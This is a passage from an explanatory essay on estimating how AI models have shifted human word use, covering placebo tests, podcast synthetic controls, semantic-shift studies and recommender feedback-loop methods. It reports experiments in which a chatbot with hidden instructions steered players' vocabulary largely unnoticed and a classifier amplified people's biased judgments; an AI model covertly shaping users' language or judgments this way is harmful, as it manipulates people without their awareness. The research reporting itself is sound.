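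Real authors do seem to differ in this direction. Before 2023, papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority contained the marker words less often than papers from English-speaking countries, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors in the first group now use models much more (72% against 37% in 2025). With the same word list, the estimate for all papers together is 68%. Weighting the two groups by their numbers of papers gives only about 61%, though the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025, and the mix of countries may have changed. The 89% may therefore be somewhat too high.

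Holzwarth and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated texts with a known share of model use, and it came within two percentage points every time. But the simulated authors all had the same vocabulary before using a model, and their unaided writing did not change over time, so the simulation checks the estimator's arithmetic but not these two assumptions.

### Running the projection where the answer is zero

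A placebo test can test the trend assumption by projecting word use to a year before ChatGPT, where any gap between projected and actual use is an error of the method. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran a series of these tests for a working paper on 398,296 Korean abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026.

Lee fitted a line to 2018–2022 for each word, so the projection for 2026 reaches four years past its last data point. The placebo runs covered the same distances. One, for example, projected a line fitted to 2017 and 2018 out to 2022. For the single-word figures, Lee counted only words that appeared at least 1.5 times as often as projected. For each distance, the table compares the largest false gap from the placebo runs with the bound for the real year, in percentage points.

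| Year | Years projected ahead | False gap, one word | Bound, one word | False gap, set of words | Bound, set of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 20.6 |
| 2026 (to August) | 4 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 33.0 |

The 2026 figure comes from a single verb meaning "suggest" or "imply", which appeared in 21.4% of abstracts against a projected 5.3%. The set for 2026 contains 47 words, and about 60% of abstracts had at least one of them, against a projected 27%. Lee chose the words using half of the journals and measured the gap in the other half. Kobak and colleagues had used the same abstracts for both steps, which can inflate the gap because words that rose by chance are more likely to be chosen.

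These results are good evidence that ordinary drift did not produce the 2026 gaps, but the error grows as the projection extends further ahead. When Lee dropped the requirement that a word be 1.5 times as frequent as projected, the largest false gap rose from 1.4 points one year ahead to 6.3 points four years ahead. Very common words caused nearly all of these errors, because a small relative change in a word that appears in half of all abstracts shifts its frequency by several points.

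The four-year figures also come from a line fitted to only two years of data. Reproducing the 2026 projection exactly on earlier years would require data from 2014, but the corpus starts in 2017. The choice of projection rule makes a fairly small difference. The single-word bound for 2026 is 16.8% with the rule of Kobak and colleagues and 19.5% with a flat baseline.

Placebo tests can also undermine a result. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, re-examined a study that tracked scientists' output after their papers first showed signs of language model use. They repeated the analysis with randomly chosen papers, with neutral keywords, and with a period before ChatGPT, and each time found a rise in output similar to the original.

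Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Lee's runs show how far Korean academic prose departs from a straight-line trend in normal years, but they can't rule out that something else changed it after 2022, such as new instructions from journals to authors. Lee has some evidence against such a confounder. The main rising words rose in about nine out of ten journals with enough abstracts to compare, and language models that Lee asked to write Korean abstracts used many of the same words.

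Topaz and Bahl, as Lee reports, object that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers a model has touched, and that researchers should not use it to say what drives model use. Lee replies with the placebo runs, which answer only part of the objection. They show that a gap of 33 points is not noise, but they do not show what share of abstracts a model must have touched to produce it.

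That share depends on how models write and what authors ask of them. To estimate it, Lee had five models produce 1,437 Korean abstracts. If authors had models draft their abstracts, between 77% and 97% of the 2026 abstracts must have come from a model. If authors had models rewrite their own drafts, the range is 66% to 90%. Light polishing could not produce the observed vocabulary even if every author did it. The estimator of Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72% on the same corpus. The share could be almost anything from 33% up, and only an assumption about how authors use models can narrow that range.

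### When authors pick up the words themselves

The attribution assumption fails once people start using the words that models overuse in their own unaided writing. Suppose models process 10% of abstracts and put a certain word in 60% of them, while unaided authors put it in 20% of theirs. The word then appears in 24% of all abstracts, and the gap of 4 points is a valid lower bound on the 10%. Now suppose unaided authors have read so much model-assisted prose that they use the word in 30% of their abstracts. The word then appears in 33% of all abstracts, which is 13 points above the original 20%. It would be false to conclude that models processed at least 13% of abstracts.

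Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate direct use of models from imitation, which they expect to have a much smaller and slower effect. Holzwarth and colleagues expect the same, and note that their estimates roughly match surveys in which researchers report using models to write. The balance between the two causes may be changing. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds that words models favour have become moderately more common in unscripted podcasts, while some authors now avoid words such as "delve" that have become known as signs of AI.

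AI-written text does not seem to fully explain the rise of the Korean word for "structural" in Lee's data. The word appeared in 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 and 15.1% in 2026, yet none of the five models used it in more than 6% of its abstracts under any instructions Lee tried. Even if those models had written every abstract in 2026 with those instructions, the word would not have reached 15%. Other models or prompts might explain the difference, or authors might now like the word more.

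Lee also found that in 2026, 7.3% of abstracts with one of the new words contained an old plain verb meaning "take a look at", compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. There was no such difference in 2019. A model rewriting whole abstracts would produce this pattern, but Lee notes that an author who had absorbed the new style would too.

None of this undermines the projection as an estimate of counterfactual frequency, because it uses no text from after 2022. It therefore excludes the models' influence, whether they wrote the words or authors copied them. Removing the model-assisted papers would not leave a sample of uninfluenced writing, because authors also imitate the models' wording in papers they write themselves. This is the interference problem from the consent example.

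To apply the method to a concept such as "consent", one would have to count, for each year, the share of texts describing one-tap agreements that call them consent. The formula of Kobak and colleagues would also need to change, because it never projects a decline. That is cautious when the aim is a lower bound on model use, but it overestimates how often people would have used a word that was already declining.

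### Records from before the AI

Data that AI has not shaped also stops growing. Holzwarth and colleagues use the same five years of data whichever year they project to, so each new year takes the projection further beyond the data, and they warn that the extrapolation becomes more tenuous with time. One response is to stop projecting and keep the old data as it is.

In 2024 Robyn Speer, who maintained the dataset wordfreq, announced that it would receive no more updates. The dataset records how often people use words in dozens of languages, based on sources such as Wikipedia, subtitles, news, social media and the web. Speer stopped updating it mainly because so much new web text came from language models that counts of it no longer described human writing. The data therefore stop at about 2021. They give a clean starting point for estimating how often people would have used a word without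 AI, but not how they would have applied it. Even a complete archive of old texts would show only how people had applied a word to the cases they happened to write about.

A language model trained only on old text can also respond to cases that appear nowhere in its training data. In late 2025, a group based mainly at the University of Zurich presented Ranke-4B, a family of such models with different training cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946.

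A researcher could take a language model whose training text ends just before a purchasing AI arrived and give it a description of a customer who presses one button without reading the terms. The model assigns a probability to any continuation, so the researcher could compare the probabilities of "she had consented" and "she had not consented", then vary the wording to see how stable the answer is. The same method would work for a standing instruction to a purchasing assistant, a case that few people would have discussed.

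A probability of 70% reflects patterns in text, not the share of speakers who would have called the act consent, and people who write a lot count for more. Text from after the cutoff can also get into the training data, for instance in a modern introduction to an old book. If developers train the model to hold a conversation using dialogues that a current model wrote, they bring back some of the influence that the cutoff was meant to keep out.

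Even a perfect model of this kind would describe usage only up to its cutoff. Using its answer as the counterfactual five years later assumes that usage would not have changed, as the frozen definition does. A researcher could use the model to forecast later usage, but the forecast would rest only on patterns in the old text. It would miss a new phone or a scandal over hidden charges, either of which could, even without AI, have changed what people call consent.

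A series of models with different cutoffs would at least allow a placebo test. Researchers could use the 1913 model to predict how people would apply a word in 1929, then compare the prediction with the 1929 model. No AI influenced anyone's language between those dates, so any mismatch would be the method's error. That error would probably be large, since the First World War falls between the two cutoffs.

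## Words in podcasts, compared with words ChatGPT does not favour

A projection from old records misses whatever happened after the records stop. One remedy is to find something the AI did not influence and observe it over the same years. Researchers can compare words rather than people, because people who use the AI pass its influence on to those who don't. If ChatGPT strongly favours "delve" and neither favours nor avoids "arc", later use of "arc" may show how use of "delve" would have changed without ChatGPT.

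Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues applied this idea to spoken English in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). Their 2026 revision uses 824,634 podcast episodes, totalling about 737,000 hours.

### Speech without a script

In unscripted conversation, speakers choose their own words, whereas a model may have chosen the words in a scientific abstract. Yakura and colleagues began with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept those in which at least two speakers took turns, then used a classifier to remove the ones that sounded scripted. They trained the classifier on three people's ratings of 399 episodes for signs of unplanned speech, such as filler words and self-corrections, and it was right about 90% of the time. A guest could still have rehearsed an answer with a chatbot,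 but wholesale copying is unlikely.

They also transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition model. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched software. A switch like that at the end of 2022 could have looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers took human texts, mostly from before its release, and had OpenAI's models polish them. A word's GPT score compares the odds that it appears in a polished text with the odds that it appears in the original:

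GPT score = ln[p_AI / (1 − p_AI)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

Here p_AI and p_human are the shares of polished and original texts that contain the word. A word that appears in 1% of originals and 3% of polished versions scores about 1.1, and a word the models neither add nor remove scores zero. The main scores come from scientific abstracts and three models available before May 2024. "Delve" scored above 4, so polishing multiplied its odds of appearing by more than 50.

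### How to build a synthetic control

A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison units, called donors, that matches the treated unit's history before the treatment. Here the treated unit is a word ChatGPT favours, the treatment is ChatGPT's release, and the donors are other words. The researchers measured each word's use as the share of podcast episodes each month that contain it.

Suppose a word appeared in 10, 12 and 14 of every 1,000 episodes in the three years before the release. Donor A stayed at 8 throughout, and donor B rose from 12 to 16 to 20. Neither donor matches the word, but their average matches it exactly. If A is still at 8 a year after the release and B has reached 24, the synthetic control is at 16. If the word is at 23, it is 7 above the control, or 44% higher.

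In general, if y_j(t) is the frequency of donor j in month t, the control is

control(t) = Σ_j w_j · y_j(t), with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

and the fitting procedure picks the weights w_j that minimise the squared gap between the word and its control before the release. Because the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, the control always stays within the range of its donors. Yakura and colleagues fitted the weights to roughly six years of data, which they smoothed first so that the fit would not chase monthly noise.

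For each favoured word, the researchers drew 100 possible donors from words with GPT scores near zero, choosing those with the most similar history. The control for "delve" ended up as 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with a few other words making up the rest. The researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each favoured word, because people who start saying "delve" may say synonyms such as "explore" less. If donor B in the example were a synonym that lost 7 episodes per 1,000 to the favoured word, the control would drop from 16 to 12.5 and the gap would grow from 7 to 10.5.

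*Model Misalignment and Language Change* made the opposite choice, comparing words that models favour with their synonyms in 22 million words of science and technology podcasts. The favoured words became more common, but they showed little sign of replacing their synonyms, of which 42 rose and 45 fell. Results for individual words were erratic in this smaller sample. The 47% rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, while "realm" and "crucial", which models also favour, fell significantly.

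### What happened to "delve"

In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" averaged 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. As a placebo test, Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 donor words as if it were "delve" and built a control for it from the others. None diverged from its control as sharply as "delve" did.

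| Podcasts | "Delve" against its control, months 13–18 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |
| Sample of all kinds | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The evidence for a rise is weaker outside science and technology. The interval for business only just reaches zero, the interval for education includes zero, and the general sample shows no clear rise. By early 2026, "delve" was below its control in every group, although only the general sample's interval excludes zero.

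The result for one word could be a fluke, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 3,535 words. They measured how much the gap between each word and its control began to grow or shrink after the release. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose and 8 fell. The rise was statistically credible for 13 words, including "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", and the fall for two, including "underscore", which is among the words the models add most often. The average change for the 36 words was 0.030 per year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 11% over 18 months. The researchers also report a median peak about 50% above the control, but this overstates the typical rise because a peak is the highest point a word reached.

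The average change was smaller for words with lower scores and close to zero across the whole vocabulary. The words that models tend to remove did not become rarer in speech.

They also ran the test with false release dates, treating each of 28 earlier months as the release and measuring the change over the following 18 months. The average change for the 36 words was 0.0004, compared with 0.033 at the true date by the same method. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT merely favoured words that were already taking off. It is weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would give, though, because neighbouring dates share nearly all their data. The period has room for only two 18-month windows that do not overlap.

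Conference talks and news writing show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant" and "comprehensive", became more common in the talks, though less so than in the abstracts of the same papers. Few groups of similarly frequent words changed as much. Speakers may have used a model to prepare their talks, so this is weaker evidence about speech than the podcasts are. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words models favour became more common in news writing, while matched comparison words did not.

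### The difference survives, but the level does not

The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words. Yakura and colleagues call this the binding assumption and concede that they can't guarantee it, since ChatGPT might shift all language to some degree. They reply that the difference between favoured and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. That is correct, and it is enough to support their main claim that a model's preferences reach human speech. But estimating how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT requires an absolute frequency, which the difference alone doesn't provide.

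Let F be the observed frequency of a favoured word and C that of its control. Let a_F and a_C be the AI's effects on each. If the two would have had the same frequency without the AI, then

F − a_F = C − a_C, so F − C = a_F − a_C

The gap F − C is how much more the AI affected the favoured word than the donors. Without the AI, the favoured word's frequency would have been C − a_C, but the comparison does not measure a_C.

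In another invented example, a favoured word and its control both appear in 10 of every 1,000 episodes before the release. Afterwards, the word appears in 15 and the control still appears in 10.

| Effect of the AI on the donors | Effect on the favoured word | Difference between the effects | Favoured word without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | 5 | 10 |
| Raised them by 2 | +7 | 5 | 8 |
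| Lowered them by 2 | +3 | 5 | 12 |

All three rows fit the same data, and the placebo tests can't distinguish between them. Those tests compare donors with other donors, so a shift that all donors share cancels out.

How large a_C could be depends on how ChatGPT affects the control words. If people swap one word for another, the effect on unrelated words is tiny. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too small an increase to displace much use of "arc" or "convey". A change of topic could have a larger effect. Science podcasts that spend more time on AI have less for planets or medicine, so "Mars" and "dose" may have become rarer because of ChatGPT, though "dose" may also have declined as talk of vaccines faded. If both had halved, the control would be 15 to 20% too low and the true rise in "delve" would be nearer 20% than 44%. A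 halving is an extreme case, and the rise persisted when the researchers chose the donors and weights in other ways. Still, the 44% estimate depends on an assumption about topics that cannot be tested with the fit before 2022.

The same problem would arise with "consent". Suppose researchers compare it with "signature" by also asking people whether a name typed into a web form is a signature. Before the purchasing AI arrives, 40% of speakers call a tap consent and 40% call a typed name a signature. Five years later the figures are 70% and 55%. If the AI did not change how people use "signature", 55% of speakers would have called a tap consent without the AI, and the AI may act. If the AI raised the figure for "signature" by 10 points, because it handles forms as well as purchases, 45% would have called a tap consent without it, and the AI may not act. In both cases, the AI's effect on "consent"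 is 15 points larger than its effect on "signature".

### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled who heard which words. They recruited 496 people online to play a guessing game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the player had to identify it. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "repair" rather than "fix". The word from each pair was chosen at random for each player.

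After 12 rounds, the players spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. They then described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players mentioned the chatbot's choice of words when asked whether they had noticed anything about its language.

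Because assignment was random, neither an earlier trend nor a difference between users and non-users can explain the result. The effect is large, but the experiment covers only a few minutes of puzzles in a single session, so it can't show whether "mug" would last until the next week.

Every group encountered a chatbot before describing the pictures. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's choice between "mug" and "cup" changes how often people say "mug" by 35 percentage points, but not how often they would have said it without the AI, which is presumably between 23% and 58% of the time. Comparing words can't establish that rate, but a group with no chatbot would have.

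Switching to a synonym also does not change the boundary of a concept. A player who says "mug" instead of "cup" uses a different word for the same objects.

### Avoiding the AI's words

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By then many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's models were changing too. When polishing abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40, while GPT-5 reduced them to 0.7 times the human level. People may have avoided the word because it made them look like AI users, or they may have come across it less often.

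Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, give a reason to think that reputation came first. They counted words in the abstracts of all 1.3 million papers posted to arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and several similar words began to appear less often in April 2024, just after researchers publicly named them as typical of ChatGPT. GPT-4o came out in May, and Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect abstracts. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. It's a common word that arouses little suspicion, and the paper that singled it out had drawn less attention.

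The drop in speech is harder to explain by editing, because podcast speakers can't delete a word from a draft. A rise followed by a fall also seems unusual for ordinary style words. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) compares nine three-year windows of computer science abstracts, the earliest starting in 2014, and reports that this pattern became much more common in the era of language models. The paper suggests that writers may be adapting to AI detectors.

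If people avoid a word because an AI favours it, the AI has still influenced them. Without ChatGPT, "delve" would not have had a bad reputation. So when use of "delve" returned to the level of its control in late 2024, ChatGPT's influence had not necessarily ended. Some speakers may have been using the word because of ChatGPT while others avoided it for the same reason, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The measured effect also depends on the date. In science and technology podcasts, it is +44% in one period and −15% in another.

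The avoidance explanation does not fit every row of the data, however. In the general sample, "delve" fell 35% below its control without ever clearly rising above it. Listeners may have learned to avoid the word before they picked it up. Or the control, fitted to data from before December 2022, may by 2026 no longer have represented what it was meant to.

### What people apply words to

All these studies of word choice measure how often people say a word, or which of two synonyms they prefer. Yakura and colleagues checked meanings only to clean their counts. For example, their software removed mentions of Taylor Swift from the count for "swift", but it did not record whether speakers had begun to describe different things as swift.

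In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) looked for changes of that kind in 37,760 papers on language technology from two periods, 2020 to 2022 and mid-2023 to 2024. They trained software to represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They then measured how similar each word was to its 100 closest neighbours, the words with the most similar numbers. Higher similarity suggests that writers use the word in a narrower range of contexts, and lower similarity suggests a wider range.

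By this measure, "ensure" narrowed towards "guarantee", often in sentences about data quality. "Utilize" broadened slightly, from using something to its full potential to simply using it. When Miletić and Falk grouped individual sentences by context, 56% of the sentences in the typical group for the new sense of "utilize" came from the later period. This is a small shift, since about half would come from that period if usage had not changed.

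The study also used GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from 2022, and the words it added or removed overlapped with the general vocabulary that had changed in real papers. This supports the link between models and word frequency, but it does not show that models changed the meanings, because the comparison covered only how often words appeared. The study also has no placebo test on an earlier pair of periods. Some of the later sentences came from a model, so a new sense of "utilize" in print may not be one that people have adopted.

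Experiments can test usage more directly by giving people the same cases with and without an AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes, such as "vaccine hesitancy", to quotes from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others did not. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the labels the quotes received. They were also more confident in their understanding of the task. Language models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels than against unassisted ones. If an AI checked its idea of a concept against such labels, some of the agreement it found would come from its own suggestions.

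That experiment measured people's choices while they could see the suggestion. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether an AI's influence carries over to new cases. They showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad. The first participants called 53% of the groups "more sad", and an image classifier trained on their answers amplified this bias to 65%.

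New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the classifier's answer for each group and could change their own. They called 49.9% of the groups "more sad" before they began working with the classifier and 61.4% in the last block of trials with it, counting only the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such increase.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring usage, because it records which cases people put under a label and shows the boundary moving. It also has a baseline from before the AI, which the game with mugs and cups lacks. But the participants were judging faces they had barely seen, and may have learned to press one button more often without changing what they count as sad. The study by Teng and colleagues is better evidence of lasting change for a word like "immoral", because it has a two-week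 follow-up.

None of these experiments follows a whole population over years, and none of the large studies of text or speech includes people's judgments of fixed cases. A synthetic control for "consent" would need both. Researchers would have to ask new samples of people about the same borderline agreements every year, and do the same for dozens of other concepts that could serve as donors. The podcast study had about 70 monthly observations from before ChatGPT to fit its weights. Researchers can still transcribe podcasts from 2017, but they can no longer collect people's judgments from that year about whether a tap is consent.

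## Film ratings with the recommender's influence subtracted

Researchers who start late may have only a snapshot of data the AI has already shaped, with no earlier judgments and nothing unaffected to compare it with. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) started with only a table of ratings from a website with a recommender system, which is software that suggests items based on earlier ratings. They tried to calculate the ratings people would have given without the suggestions. This is early work, first presented at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2016, and later researchers have mostly relied on richer data. But the strategy is general. It consists of writing an equation for how the influence turns original opinions into observed ones, then solving it for the originals.

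### The feedback equation

Suppose people who rate *Alien* highly tend to rate *The Thing* highly too. The site suggests *The Thing* to someone who liked *Alien*, and that person watches it and gives it five stars. The table now contains a rating that would not exist without the recommender. The new rating also makes the two films look more alike, so the site suggests the pair to more people. Sinha and colleagues write this as

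R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S)

R_obs is the observed table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. R_true holds the ratings users would have given without the recommender, including any effect of friends and advertisements. S records how similarly people rate each pair of items, so R_obs S gives the ratings the recommender predicts. H has a 1 wherever a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry.

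Nobody knows H. Sinha and colleagues think it would take interviews with the users to find out. Gleich (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a talk with the same title as the paper, adds that people may not remember an advertisement that influenced them, so even interviews could fail. Five assumptions make the equation solvable:

1. The recommender works through similarity between items, as the equation describes.
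2. Users accept recommendations at random, all with the same probability, so an average can replace H.
3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. A single number α, between 0 and 1, describes the strength of the feedback, and successive rounds count with weights α, α², α³ and so on.
5. The feedback is weak enough that the sum of all these rounds is finite.

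### Solving for the original ratings

The researchers first subtract each user's average rating and put all items on the same scale. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method, to split the table into a sum of simple patterns. In one pattern, for example, some users might rate horror films above their own average while others rate them below. Each pattern's weight in the table is called its singular value.

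Under the five assumptions, feedback leaves the patterns alone and changes only their weights. If a pattern has weight σ_true without the recommender, each further round multiplies its contribution by ασ_true², and the rounds add up to

σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

Solving for the original weight gives the formula in the paper:

σ_true = −1 / (2ασ_obs) + √(1 / (4α²σ_obs²) + 1/α)

For an observed weight of 2 and a strength of 1, this is −0.25 + √1.0625, or 0.78. The table shows the result for other values.

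| Observed weight | Original weight as α approaches 0 | Original weight if α = 0.25 | Original weight if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.90 | 0.98 |

We can't tell from the snapshot which column is right. An original weight of 0.78 with a strength α of 1 produces an observed weight of 2, and so does an original weight of 1.24 with an α of 0.25. As in the consent example, there is one equation with two unknowns. The method recovers the ratings only up to a scaling factor, but the choice of α still matters because it changes the patterns' relative strengths. A pattern with an observed weight of 2 is four times as strong as one with 0.5. Without the recommender, it would have been 2.6 times as strong if α is 0.25 and 1.9 times as strong if α is 1.

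Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real data. They chose this value because it gives the sharpest contrast between observed and recovered ratings, and did not estimate it.

### Testing the method

To measure influence, the researchers plot the recovered ratings against the observed ones and fit a straight line for each item. Ratings far enough off the line count as influenced, and a dataset's score is the share of such ratings. But people's tastes can also put ratings off the line, because the formula shrinks strong patterns more than weak ones, and a pattern can be strong just because many people share a taste for horror. The score therefore needs to be checked against data where the amount of influence is known.

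The best check is a simulation, where the researchers know which ratings the recommender caused. They generated ratings for 1,000 users and 100 items, then ran ten rounds of recommendations that some users accepted. The method identified the recommended ratings well, though less well when there were fewer initial ratings, and the overall score rose in line with the true amount of influence. However, the simulated recommender used item similarity, as the equation assumes. The simulation also tested how well the method finds influenced ratings, which is easier than recovering the rating each user would have given without the recommender.

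For the real datasets, the ground truth is much thinner.

| Data | Known influence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two datasets | None according to Sinha and colleagues, but the site had a recommender | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| MusicLab (songs), weaker influence | Most users saw how often others had downloaded each song | 0.11 |
| MusicLab (songs), stronger influence | Most users saw the songs sorted by downloads | 0.15 |
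| Beer, wine and food reviews, four datasets | No explicit recommender, according to Gleich | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Netflix (films and television) | A recommender of unknown effect | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (films), three datasets | A recommender of unknown effect | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

Jester recommended jokes to its users, as its builders describe in *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001), so it is not the case free of recommender influence that it was meant to be here. New users rated a fixed set of jokes, then rated others that Jester chose for them. The fixed set had ten jokes in the 100-joke version, and the higher-scoring Jester dataset has about 25 ratings per user, so more than half of its ratings probably concern jokes that the recommender picked. Its low score means that either the influence was weak or the method missed it. Jester's recommender grouped users by taste and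 did not compare items, so the feedback equation does not describe it.

MusicLab, the experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts), provides better evidence because the researchers controlled how much users saw of each other's choices. The score is higher where the influence was stronger, as it should be, though this is a single comparison. Sinha and colleagues mistakenly describe the weaker condition as having no download counts. According to *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008), 5,708 of the condition's 7,149 participants saw them, and the other 1,441, whom the site chose at random, did not. The ratings from those 1,441 show what uninfluenced listeners thought of the songs, so they could have been used to test the recovered ratings directly, but Sinha and colleagues use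 the experiment only to compare scores.

For MovieLens, the score rises with the size of the dataset, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to influence building up over time. A NIPS reviewer of *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2016) suspected that the scores instead follow the number of ratings per item. The three MovieLens datasets can't separate the two explanations, because ratings per film also rise with dataset size, from about 140 to 390 to 1,360. Netflix has about 6,000 ratings per film and a lower score, so ratings per film can't fully explain the scores. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) provides independent evidence that the influence exists. It finds that the site's own recommender strongly affects which films people rate, and concludes that the dataset records how users interact with MovieLens more than how they respond to films.

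Sinha and colleagues read the lower Netflix score as a sign that its recommender matched people's tastes better. They may be right, but if a low score can mean either little influence or good recommendations, it doesn't measure influence alone. Some of the scores fit common sense. Of 40 television series with several seasons, 31 scored higher for the first season than for the second. Viewers who liked the first season hardly need a recommender to find the next. Obscure Indian films scored high, while *Lagaan*, which had an Oscar nomination, scored lowest among the Indian films.

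The most awkward results come from the review sites, such as BeerAdvocate, which had no explicit recommender but scored 0.22, not far below Netflix. Gleich explains that the model has only two categories, true and recommended, so it attributes any kind of feedback to the recommender. The method therefore can't separate the recommender's effect from a confounder's.

### Why the influence has to be small

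Gleich writes in his slides that "Doing this is impossible", but argues that a strong enough model can still be useful. The paper calls R_true a "convenient fiction", an idealised table that may correspond to nothing real. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) still starts from an unobserved list of each user's true preferences.

The more restrictive condition, according to Gleich, is that the recommender must not be powerful enough to "change the world", and the data must cover a period without big changes. For "consent", this would rule out the cases that matter most. Suppose each row of a table is a speaker, each column is a kind of agreement, and each entry is how readily that speaker calls it consent, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the AI makes every speaker half a point more lenient about every kind of agreement, subtracting each speaker's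 average removes the whole change, so the method would recover the same table as if the AI had done nothing. But the rule in the consent example depends on the absolute level of the ratings, which a comparison between kinds of agreement doesn't supply.

Strong feedback makes the original weights hard to estimate even where the averages don't change. With α at 1, an original weight of 0.90 produces an observed weight of 4.7, and an original weight of 0.99 produces one of about 50. Almost any large observed weight therefore gives an estimate of the original weight near 1. With α at 0.25, the same observed weights give estimates of 1.62 and 1.96. The estimate approaches 1/√α as the observed weight grows, so when the influence is large, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed α.

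The recovered weights also depend on the form of the equation. Suppose the recommender ran for only one round, so that σ_obs = σ_true + ασ_true³. An observed weight of 2 with a strength of 1 then gives an original weight of 1, compared with 0.78 under unlimited rounds. One of the NIPS reviewers objected that popular types of recommender do not fit the equation, which makes it hard to judge the recovered ratings. A film recommender at least has a known design, but nobody has an equation for how an AI that talks to people influences them through its arguments, the defaults it sets and what its users repeat to others.

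### What better records can add

The operator of a recommender usually has information that a snapshot leaves out, such as the recommender's own predictions. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses those predictions to correct for the recommender's influence. For example, a site might suggest dramas to two people, one of whom also likes horror and the other science fiction. If both rate the dramas highly, the site treats their tastes as the same and keeps suggesting dramas. The correction reweights each rating according to how likely the site was to recommend that item, given its past data. In simulations, this improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. But the model assumes each user has fixed true preferences, so it covers recommenders that affect which opinions people reveal, not ones that change those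 opinions.

Outsiders may be able to learn something about a platform's influence by watching people over time. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) proves that a platform's effect on what people consume can be identified without experiments, even when past behaviour fully determines its recommendations. The proof requires outside events that change what people watch, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin that sends viewers to videos about it, and a platform that responds to the change. Two people who watched the same things this week may have watched different things last week, and the platform may recommend different videos to them as a result. If last week's viewing has no other effect on next week's, any difference in what they watch next comes from the recommendations. This comparison generally takes two outside events.

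The proof assumes people are independent of one another, which speakers of a language are not. It also requires the right events to happen. Without either that structure or an experiment, adjustment can fail badly. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) compares estimates based on users who chose a feature for themselves with randomised experiments on the same population. Even after several standard adjustments for plausible confounders, the estimated effect had the wrong sign in all cases but one.

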